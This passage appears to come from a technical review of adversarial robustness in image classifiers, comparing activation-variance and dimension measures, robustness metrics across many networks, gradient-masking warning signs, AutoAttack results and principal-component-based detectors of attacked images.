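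The filter weights show the opposite pattern from the activations. Gavrikov and Keuper ran a principal component analysis on the nine weights of each filter, pooled over all layers. The first component accounted for 67% of the variance in the standard networks, while the variance in the robust networks was spread more evenly across components. The two results are compatible because the variance of activations depends on the images as well as the weights, and most of the pooled filters come from layers far beyond the first.

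Standard ImageNet networks had very diverse filters but almost no robustness, so Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that filter quality isn't a sufficient criterion for robustness. The difference between robust and standard filters also shrank on harder datasets, with a divergence score of 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet. However, the ImageNet networks were smaller and less robust, and their score leaves out the first layer, where they have larger filters.

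### Lower or higher dimension

Panda and Roy, and also Kong and colleagues, found that the more robust networks had a lower effective dimension. But Nassar and colleagues pushed the spectrum of a small MNIST network toward $1/n$, which made the network more robust and raised its effective dimension.

The two studies' results may be consistent if robust networks have exponents closer to 1, whether the standard networks start above or below it. Kong and colleagues' standard networks had exponents below 1, and adversarial training raised them. Nassar and colleagues' standard network had a much lower effective dimension than a $1/n$ spectrum gives, which suggests an exponent above 1, and the penalty lowered the exponent.

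Panda and Roy's published variance shares don't show whether their networks' exponents are above or below 1. The first 100 components of Conv1 held 76% of the variance after standard training and 90% after NoL. If a single power law covered all 699 components, the exponents would be about 1.05 and 1.3, so NoL would have moved the exponent away from 1 while making the network more robust. But this estimate depends on the first nine components, which Kong and colleagues left out of their fit. If those nine held half of the standard network's variance, the exponent for the rest would be about 0.95.

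Some of Nassar and colleagues' deeper networks were robust without a $1/n$ spectrum, and others had one without becoming more robust, which counts against the idea that robustness depends on how close the exponent is to 1. A layer also may not have a single exponent to compare with 1. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* reports separate exponents for the leading and later components, both in its locally trained networks and in networks with ordinary end-to-end training. One could be below 1 and the other above it. The paper also cites a recent finding of two exponents in mouse visual cortex, where the case for $1/n$ began.

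Nassar and colleagues' penalty moved the earlier layers only part of the way to $1/n$, so they proposed that future work use a target exponent that starts high in the first layer and falls to 1 in the last. This would give early layers exponents above 1, whereas the robust ResNets of Kong and colleagues had exponents below 1 throughout.

A more cautious reading is that dimension can rise or fall as a network becomes more robust, depending on its initial dimension and what makes it robust. Handwritten digits are simpler than photographs, so an MNIST network may begin with its variance in few components. The penalty used by Nassar and colleagues then directly spreads the variance across more components. Adversarial training on photographs can instead reduce the response to fine detail, which concentrates the variance in fewer components. Either change may make the network less sensitive to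 attacks, though neither study isolates its effect.

Some of the disagreement also arises because papers use "dimension" for different quantities. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that robust accuracy falls as dimension rises across 18 networks. They measure the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, not the dimension of its activations. They sample this set by adjusting the pixels of random noise until the network is confident enough, then compute the participation ratio of the resulting images.

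| Study | What the dimension describes | More robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Panda and Roy | Conv1 activations, CIFAR-10 | lower |
| Kong and colleagues | activations at each layer, ImageNet | lower |
| Nassar and colleagues | hidden activations of a one-layer network, MNIST | higher |
| Gavrikov and Keuper | shapes of 3 × 3 filters in all layers | higher |
| Salvatore and colleagues | images confidently assigned to a class, CIFAR-10 | lower |

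Salvatore and colleagues measured a dimension of about 10 for real photographs of one class, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended wide ResNet. They argue that a set with so many dimensions fills nearly all of image space, so every image lies close to every class.

In a simplified model, they treat the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. The expected squared distance from a random point to its surface is approximately

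$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The 6 comes from the fact that two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. Each dimension that the ellipsoid covers removes one such contribution. For CIFAR-10 the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that covers every dimension.

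That is a large reduction but not yet an adversarial example, since an attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a squared length of about 3. The model makes it plausible that high dimension contributes to vulnerability, and the real sets may lie much closer to photographs than a random ellipsoid does.

The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. Random noise has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072. If a tiny adjustment makes a network confident, the adjusted images are still mostly noise and keep almost the full dimension. A robust network should require larger adjustments, which leave more structure in the images. The dimension would then partly measure how easily small changes affect the network's output, which is close to what robust accuracy measures. The fixed threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, since their confidence on correctly classified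 CIFAR-10 images is typically only 60–70%.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) likewise links lower effective dimensionality to better accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks) across ImageNet and CIFAR models. The main exceptions under AutoAttack were ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on CIFAR. The ResNet exception matters because most work on activation spectra uses ResNets.

### Displacement and accuracy in 48 small networks

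Ismalej and colleagues tested whether the distance that an attack moves the activations ranks networks correctly by robustness. They trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with three random starts for each kind of training and each of five budgets. Their results are not evidence about convolutional networks, or about early layers, because they measured only the last hidden layer of fully connected networks.

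Besides FGSM, they trained on two other one-step attacks that scale the gradient differently. The length-scaled attack gives the whole change a fixed Euclidean length. The peak-scaled attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, with the largest gradient getting the full budget.

The peak-scaled group looked most robust when judged by the accuracy it lost to its own attack, but its activations made it look the least robust of the defended groups. The following figures are averages over all three attacks.

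| Budget | Normalised displacement of the peak-scaled group | Neighbour recovery of the peak-scaled group |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.095 | 77% |
| 16/255 | 0.153 | 55% |
| 32/255 | 0.233 | 30% |

The FGSM-trained group had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery, with the length-scaled group in between. Ismalej and colleagues computed these values in a three-dimensional embedding of the activations.

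However, the accuracy ranking used each group's results on its own attack only, and these attacks differed in strength. At the 16/255 level, the average Euclidean length of the change to the input was 1.33 for FGSM, 0.76 for the length-scaled attack and 0.32 for the peak-scaled attack. The accuracy figures for every combination of group and attack allow a fairer comparison, and are shown here as percentage points lost at the 16/255 level.

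| Trained on | Lost to its own attack | Lost to FGSM | Average loss over all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.6 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Length-scaled attack | 22.0 | 23.1 | 16.7 |
| Peak-scaled attack | 8.9 | 37.8 | 26.2 |
| Clean images only | | 59.7 | 39.6 |

The last column puts the three defended groups in the same order as displacement and recovery. The same is true at 8/255 and 32/255, so the reversal comes entirely from giving each group a different test. (At 32/255, FGSM training lowered clean accuracy. If one ranks by accuracy under attack instead of accuracy lost, the length-scaled group comes first there, but the peak-scaled group is still last.)

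The peak-scaled group did badly mainly because it had trained on weaker attacks. Its perturbations at 32/255 were about as long as FGSM's at 8/255. At these two settings, each group lost a little under half as much accuracy to its own attack as an undefended network did.

Accuracy loss and displacement rank the three groups in the same order but differ in how much improvement they show from peak-scaled training. Under FGSM at 32/255, the undefended networks lost 85.6 points of accuracy, the peak-scaled group 72.1 and the FGSM-trained group 32.6. Their displacements were 0.414, 0.300 and 0.206, respectively. Peak-scaled training achieved about a quarter of FGSM training's improvement in accuracy loss, but more than half of its improvement in displacement. Although the peak-scaled group's activations moved less than the undefended networks' did, most of the images were still misclassified.

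### What 1,344 networks show about measures in general

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying eight settings, including architecture, training method, batch size and data augmentation. They tested measures based on the weights, the gradients and the distance to class boundaries. Their results show that a measure can appear reliable in one set of networks and fail in another, though they did not test variance spectra of activations.

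Their target was the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. The network with the smallest gap could have no robustness at all. A network that misclassifies every attacked image has a gap of zero, while one with robust accuracy of 100% on the training images and 60% on the test images has a gap of 40 points.

Local Lipschitzness measures how far the output moves relative to the size of a change to the image. Of the measures tested, it is the most like clean-to-attacked distance. Networks with higher values, and so more sensitive outputs, tended to have smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues computed the measures on training images, where a network that has memorised its data can be very stable and still fail on new images. This helps to explain surprising correlations like this one.

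Kim and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of networks the same way and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Some correlations changed considerably when the comparison included only networks with the same architecture.

| Measure | Correlation with the gap, all networks | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size of the weights | 0.18 | 0.37 |
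| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Product of the layers' largest stretches | −0.13 | 0.03 |

The product of the largest stretches (last row) had almost no relation to the gap even within one architecture, which is a reason to be cautious about using it as a measure.

Kim and colleagues also changed one setting at a time and found that the correlations varied widely for every measure. Part of this variation arises because some correlations are calculated from only two networks. When only the number of attack steps in training changes, from 1 to 10, each correlation must be either 1 or −1. For local Lipschitzness these values averaged −0.48, which implies the reported standard deviation of 0.88. About 74% of the comparisons therefore gave −1 and 26% gave 1, which is a real tendency but a poor basis for choosing between two particular networks.

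The norm of the input gradient was the most consistent measure. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) still calls finding a reliable metric challenging. Kim and colleagues used ten-step PGD instead of AutoAttack to save computation, so some of the robust accuracies they used to calculate their gaps may be too high.

### Between training regimes and within one

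A measure can correlate strongly with robust accuracy across training regimes but have no correlation, or the opposite one, within each regime. Kim and colleagues discuss this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within separate groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. The invented figures below show how this could happen with first-layer variance.

| Training | Variance in the first 100 components | Robust accuracy |
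|---|---|---|
| Standard, network 1 | 70% | 3% |
| Standard, network 2 | 72% | 2% |
| Standard, network 3 | 74% | 1% |
| PGD, network 1 | 84% | 50% |
| PGD, network 2 | 86% | 48% |
| PGD, network 3 | 88% | 46% |

Across all six networks, the correlation between variance and accuracy is 0.96. Within each regime it is −1, so someone who used the variance to choose among the PGD-trained networks would pick the worst one.

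This can happen because the two comparisons involve different changes. Switching from standard to PGD training changes the first layer and also makes the later layers less sensitive, so variance and accuracy rise together. Two PGD-trained networks may differ only in training length or data augmentation. Longer training could concentrate the variance further while the network overfits to the attacked training images and loses robust accuracy on new ones.

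Even without a reversal, ranking networks within a regime is much harder because the differences are smaller. The defended CIFAR-10 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper collected had an average robust accuracy of 56.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Undefended networks usually have almost no robust accuracy. A measure can therefore be accurate enough to separate defended from undefended networks but too inaccurate to rank the defended ones.

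Panda and Roy ordered six networks, one per regime, so their ordering can't be used to compare networks within a regime. Kong and colleagues' set mixes regimes and architectures. Kim and colleagues found measures that work only under particular conditions. For example, boundary thickness, the width of the region between two classes, correlated strongly with the robust generalisation gap among networks with PGD-style adversarial training, but hardly at all across the whole set.

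*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a stricter test for ordinary image corruptions. The test keeps the training data, classes and model family fixed and changes only the test images. It first correlates each measure with the results, then checks whether the two change in the same direction when a single training setting changes. Finally, a fixed rule uses the measure to select a network before anyone sees the results on the corrupted images. Repeating this procedure with strong white-box attacks and several networks per regime would show whether Conv1 variance or clean-to-attacked distance can select the more robust of two networks given the same kind of training.

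## Weak attacks, and the use of the measures to detect attacked images

Testing whether a measure predicts robust accuracy requires reliable values of robust accuracy. When an attack fails on an image, either no change within the budget causes a misclassification or the attack was too weak to find one that does. If some networks were tested with weaker attacks than others, a measure could predict the reported accuracies but not the networks' actual robustness.

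### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The paper lists five results that suggest masking:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones. Extra steps should help, so the multi-step attack has probably got stuck.
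2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has more information.
3. Attacks without any budget limit still fail on some images, although they could replace the image altogether.
4. Random changes within the budget cause wrong labels where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. Raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate, although a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

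One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box one. Athalye and colleagues then reduced the accuracy to 30% with a better white-box attack, while adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%.

### The attacks on Panda and Roy's networks

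Panda and Roy tested their CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and each cell below gives the accuracies in that order. They left out most values under 5%.

| Training | Black-box PGD, 20 steps | White-box PGD, 7 steps | White-box PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoL + PGD | 57.6 / 53.7 / 49.8% | 63 / 59 / 57% | 59.2 / 45 / 30.1% |
| PGD | 54.2 / 50.3 / 46% | 58.4 / 48 / 42% | 57.3 / 42.8 / 28% |
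| NoL + ensemble | 82.7 / 79 / 71% | 29 / 21 / 16.5% | all under 5% |
| NoL | 37 / 36.1 / 33.2% | 8.8 / 8.2 / 7.1% | all under 5% |
| Ensemble | 80.2 / 74.4 / 63% | 0.8% / under 5% / under 5% | all under 5% |
| Standard | 7.5 / 6.2% / under 5% | all under 5% | all under 5% |

At 8/255, the 20-step black-box attack reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 54.2%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 57.3%. The black-box attack was also stronger against NoL + PGD, and against both kinds of training on CIFAR-100. The black-box images came from another PGD-trained network, which explains why they transferred well. But a white-box attacker could train such a network too, so this doesn't explain why the white-box attack did worse.

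The network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 54.2%, and could be lower because an attacker can try both attacks on every image. If the two attacks succeeded on entirely different images, the network would classify only 11.5% of the images correctly under both. The accuracy under both attacks is probably much nearer 54.2%, since the same images tend to be vulnerable to both. The white-box attack was stronger again at the larger budgets, so this is a mild case of the warning sign.

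NoL's accuracy under seven-step white-box PGD fell only from 8.8% to 7.1% as the budget quadrupled. The attack's settings are a simpler explanation for this than masking, though masking is possible. With a step size of 2/255, seven steps can move a pixel by at most 14/255. An attack that started from the clean image could not reach a limit of 16/255 or 32/255, so it would produce the same images for both. Accuracy differs between these two budgets, so the attack probably started from a random point, as Panda and Roy's description of PGD also indicates.

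A random start can move a pixel the rest of the way to the limit, but it is equally likely to move it in the wrong direction. If all seven steps push a pixel the same way, its average shift in that direction is 7.9/255 at a budget of 8/255, 10.9/255 at 16/255 and 12.5/255 at 32/255. The useful shift therefore grows by less than 60% when the budget quadruples.

The step limit can't explain NoL's results under black-box PGD with 20 steps, because 20 steps can move a pixel by 40/255. Accuracy still fell only from 37% to 33.2%. Attacks made on another network may already fool NoL at 8/255 on most of the images where they can fool it at all, but the result is another reason for caution.

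Multi-step attacks were much stronger than one-step attacks, as they should be. When Panda and Roy compared types of noise, the NoL network had 62.5% accuracy under white-box FGSM at 8/255, and the standard network had 50.6%. Seven-step PGD reduced these to 8.8% and less than 5%. Panda and Roy didn't report a random-search attack or an attack without a budget limit. Their largest budget, 32/255, is an eighth of the pixel scale. At 128/255, an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square, and accuracy would have to fall to 10%.

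### What remains of the match with variance

The main evidence for Panda and Roy's measures is that they rank the six networks in the same order as seven-step white-box PGD does. The table doesn't fully establish the PGD order, because the accuracy for standard training is missing and could be anything under 5%. Ensemble training has 0.8%, so the standard network may have been the more accurate of the two.

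The order of the two middle networks, NoL + ensemble and NoL, depends on stopping the attack early. After seven steps, NoL + ensemble kept 29% accuracy and NoL kept 8.8%, but both fell below 5% after 20. Athalye and colleagues argue that an evaluation should not limit the attacker's computing power, because a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. By this standard, the seven-step results show only how quickly the two networks fail, and their difference in variance does not correspond to any known difference in robustness.

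With 20 steps, four networks have accuracy close to zero and the two PGD-trained ones are 1.9 points apart. Variance and distance therefore correctly rank the PGD-trained networks above the other four, even though NoL + ensemble had nearly as much variance as the PGD-trained network. NoL + PGD also beat PGD training alone under every attack in the table, as the measures predict, but there was only one network of each kind, so this may be chance.

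Panda and Roy write that NoL on its own isn't a strong defence against either kind of attack. They expect NoL + PGD to fail when the budget is much larger than in training, and NoL + ensemble to fail against attackers who can query the network for its full confidence scores. They also argue that the smoother loss surface under NoL suggests less gradient masking. They state that NoL and NoL + ensemble both have white-box accuracy above 25%, but their table doesn't support this for both.

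### AutoAttack and public leaderboards

Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and Square is a black-box attack that uses random search instead of gradients.

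The two PGD versions differ in the loss they increase. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. If a network's class scores are all multiplied by a large number, its predicted labels stay the same, but the probability of the correct class can round to 1, which makes the cross-entropy gradient zero. The other version uses the ratio of two differences between class scores, which doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number.

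The 2020 paper ran the four attacks in 49 tests of published defences.

| Attack | Tests in which it lowered the published accuracy | Largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD version with cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| PGD version with rescaled loss | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 | 59 points |
| Square | 17 | 70 points |

An attack can therefore work well on most networks but overestimate one network's accuracy by 50 points or more. Such an error would ruin a comparison between accuracy and any internal measure.

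RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also lists lower values when someone finds a better attack. In April 2026, the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that no better attack had lowered was 73.71%, from a wide ResNet trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel (2026) calculates in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's 98 defended networks have an average accuracy under attack of 53.44%. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of undefended networks with the same or a similar architecture.

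The leaderboard entries for MeanSparse are directly relevant to activation variance, because MeanSparse takes an already defended network and adds operators that suppress small variations of the activations around their mean. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which Bunzel still gives as the highest accuracy. But a stronger attack reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without the operators. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench likewise lists 44.78% for MeanSparse under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the stronger attack, compared with 42.66% for the original network. Reducing the variation in activations thus seemed to improve robustness until someone adapted the attack to it.

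Other methods that shaped activations or gradients did far worse. A defence that restricts the hidden space of a network kept 0.28% accuracy, and one that regularises the Jacobian kept 0.26%. The second result is a reason to test the networks of Nassar and colleagues with stronger attacks, because Jacobian regularisation looked better than the spectral penalty there.

Under 20-step PGD, Panda and Roy's PGD-trained network had accuracies of 57.3% at 8/255, 42.8% at 16/255 and 28% at 32/255. Two other adversarially trained networks were less accurate under AutoAttack. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a similar PGD-trained network with 18 layers had accuracies of 46.95%, 22.29% and 11.48% at the same budgets. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy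 of 17.93% at 16/255. The comparison is only approximate because the networks differ in training, and possibly in the budgets they trained with.

AutoAttack is stronger than 20-step PGD, but the difference can be small. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD in 2017, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack. The best plain ResNet-18 on RobustBench reaches 55.54%, and it was trained with ten million synthetic images. It would therefore be surprising if Panda and Roy's network kept 57.3% under AutoAttack, though nobody appears to have tested it.

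AutoAttack can greatly overestimate a defence's robustness, although *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a randomised ensemble with 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and almost zero under attacks designed for that ensemble. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* found two other defences against which a black-box attack was stronger than AutoAttack's white-box attacks, which is one of the warning signs of a weak attack.

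*Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated system that checks for masking before it runs the main attacks. One check compares white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15. If the threshold means 15 percentage points of accuracy, Panda and Roy's difference of 3.1 points would not trigger it. Such a check may catch severe masking but miss errors large enough to change which of two similar networks ranks as more robust.

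### Why random noise needs an averaged attack

A network that adds new random noise each time it processes an image also gives a different gradient each time. An attack that uses only one of these gradients follows the noise as well as the direction that raises the loss. The remedy is to average the gradients over several draws of the noise $z_t$ before each step:

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x L(f(x, z_t), y)$$

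Suppose the true gradient at one pixel is 1 and noisy estimates of it have a standard deviation of 2. A single estimate has the wrong sign 31% of the time. Averaging 25 estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.4, and the sign is wrong 0.6% of the time.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, applied this to parametric noise injection, in which training also sets the strength of the noise. Parametric noise injection had passed all five checks for masking. They trained ResNet-50 networks with it on attacked images from 100 ImageNet classes and compared them with networks trained the same way without noise. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD for the version with one noise strength per layer.

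| Budget | Without noise | Noise in the weights, ordinary attack | Noise in the weights, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to add 5 to 10 points of accuracy, but under the averaged attack the networks with noise did worse than those without it. The pattern was the same when the noise was added to the activations, and also for a transformer on all 1,000 classes, where averaging just five draws removed the apparent gain under PGD.

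The five warning signs can reveal masking but can't rule it out. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checks, and note that even this may miss some cases. RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding networks with randomness in the forward pass.

The results of Preble and colleagues still need this check. NoL doesn't, since its average template is fixed at test time.

### Detecting attacked images from their principal components

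Panda and Roy noticed that clean and attacked activations in Conv1 nearly coincide along the leading components and separate along later ones. They point out that this agrees with earlier work on detecting attacked images. Detection differs from measuring a network's robustness because a detector receives one image but not its clean version. It therefore can't compute a clean-to-attacked distance and has to test whether the image differs from typical clean ones.

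The earlier work is by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, who analysed the images themselves and not activations. They computed the principal components of the training images and divided each coordinate of a new image by its standard deviation in the training data:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top x$$

The columns of $U$ are the components, and $\Sigma$ contains their variances. This is the same kind of whitening that Nassar and colleagues applied to a hidden layer. It magnifies small changes in directions where clean images hardly vary. The detector then computes the variance of an image's last coordinates (from the 2,500th of 3,072 onward on CIFAR-10) and treats a high value as a sign of an attack.

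Hendrycks and Gimpel scored the detector by the probability that a random attacked image has a higher value than a random clean one. For FGSM, this probability was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For a multi-step attack, it was 100%, 92.8% and 92.4%, respectively.

The detector could achieve these scores without detecting anything specific to attacks. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so it also adds far more than the usual variation along the last components. Such a detector would probably flag many images with harmless camera noise.

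Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to produce attacked images with normal values. They failed on MNIST but succeeded on 8% of the CIFAR-10 images, and they warned that future attacks might bypass all their detectors completely. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) confirmed this for attackers who knew about the detector. It reported similar failures for ten detection methods in all, and traced the strong MNIST result to a peculiarity of that dataset.

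### The (k, p) point

Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, applied principal component analysis to each image separately. They treated the 224 rows of an ImageNet image as the data points, so the method needs no other images. They then rebuilt the image from fewer and fewer components, starting with all 224, until the network's label changed. In the (k, p) point, k is the number of components at which the label changed, and p is the probability the network then gave to the original label.

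The idea is that attacks often rely on fine detail. If the wrong label depends on small components, removing just a few of them should eliminate it, while the correct label of a clean photograph should survive with fewer components.

The experiments covered three networks with three attacks each, using 100 attacked images for every combination and 128 clean ones. A simple classifier given only the (k, p) points was right 94.81% of the time on the combination it was trained on. On the other combinations the average detection rate was 93.36%, which suggests the pattern isn't specific to one network or attack.

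The rate is less impressive in practice, where attacked images are presumably rare. If one image in 1,000 is attacked and the detector correctly classifies 93.36% of both clean and attacked images, only about one in 70 of the images it flags will have been attacked.

Jere and colleagues call the (k, p) point a metric for the robustness of networks, but they used it only to classify images and didn't compare it with robust accuracy. The attackers in their tests had full access to the network but didn't try to avoid the detector. The method also needs images with many rows, so it isn't suitable for the 32-row images of CIFAR-10.

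### Detectors that use activations

Other detectors apply similar statistics to a network's layers. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) describes one by Li and Li that computes principal components of the features and passes the results through a series of classifiers. A student thesis, *Btech thesis report on adversarial attack detection and purification* (2022), describes a similar detector in which each layer has its own classifier. The classifier receives the image's coordinates along the layer's principal components, together with their minimum, maximum and quartiles.

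In 2018, Carrara, Falchi and colleagues used distances between activations instead. Their first detector searched one layer for the training images whose activations were closest to those of the new image. A later version recorded the image's distance from reference points for the classes in every layer. These distances tended to change from layer to layer differently for attacked images than for genuine ones. This agrees with the growing gap other researchers measured between clean and attacked activations.

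The detectors worked well against common attacks, but Carrara and colleagues tested them only against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use. They left informed attackers to future work.

This omission matters because a detector responds to a side effect of the attacks its designers tried. An image can be misclassified without that side effect, and an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to avoid causing it. Even an attacker who doesn't know about the detector may succeed. Athalye and colleagues examined a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a statistic of the distances between an input and its neighbours. It failed to detect attacked images that the network misclassified with high confidence, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

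Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped that combining several detectors would at least force attackers to make larger, more visible changes. They had some evidence for this from another of their detectors, which used the network's output probabilities. Evading it increased the average Euclidean length of the change from 0.43 to between 1.08 and 2.82. But Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.
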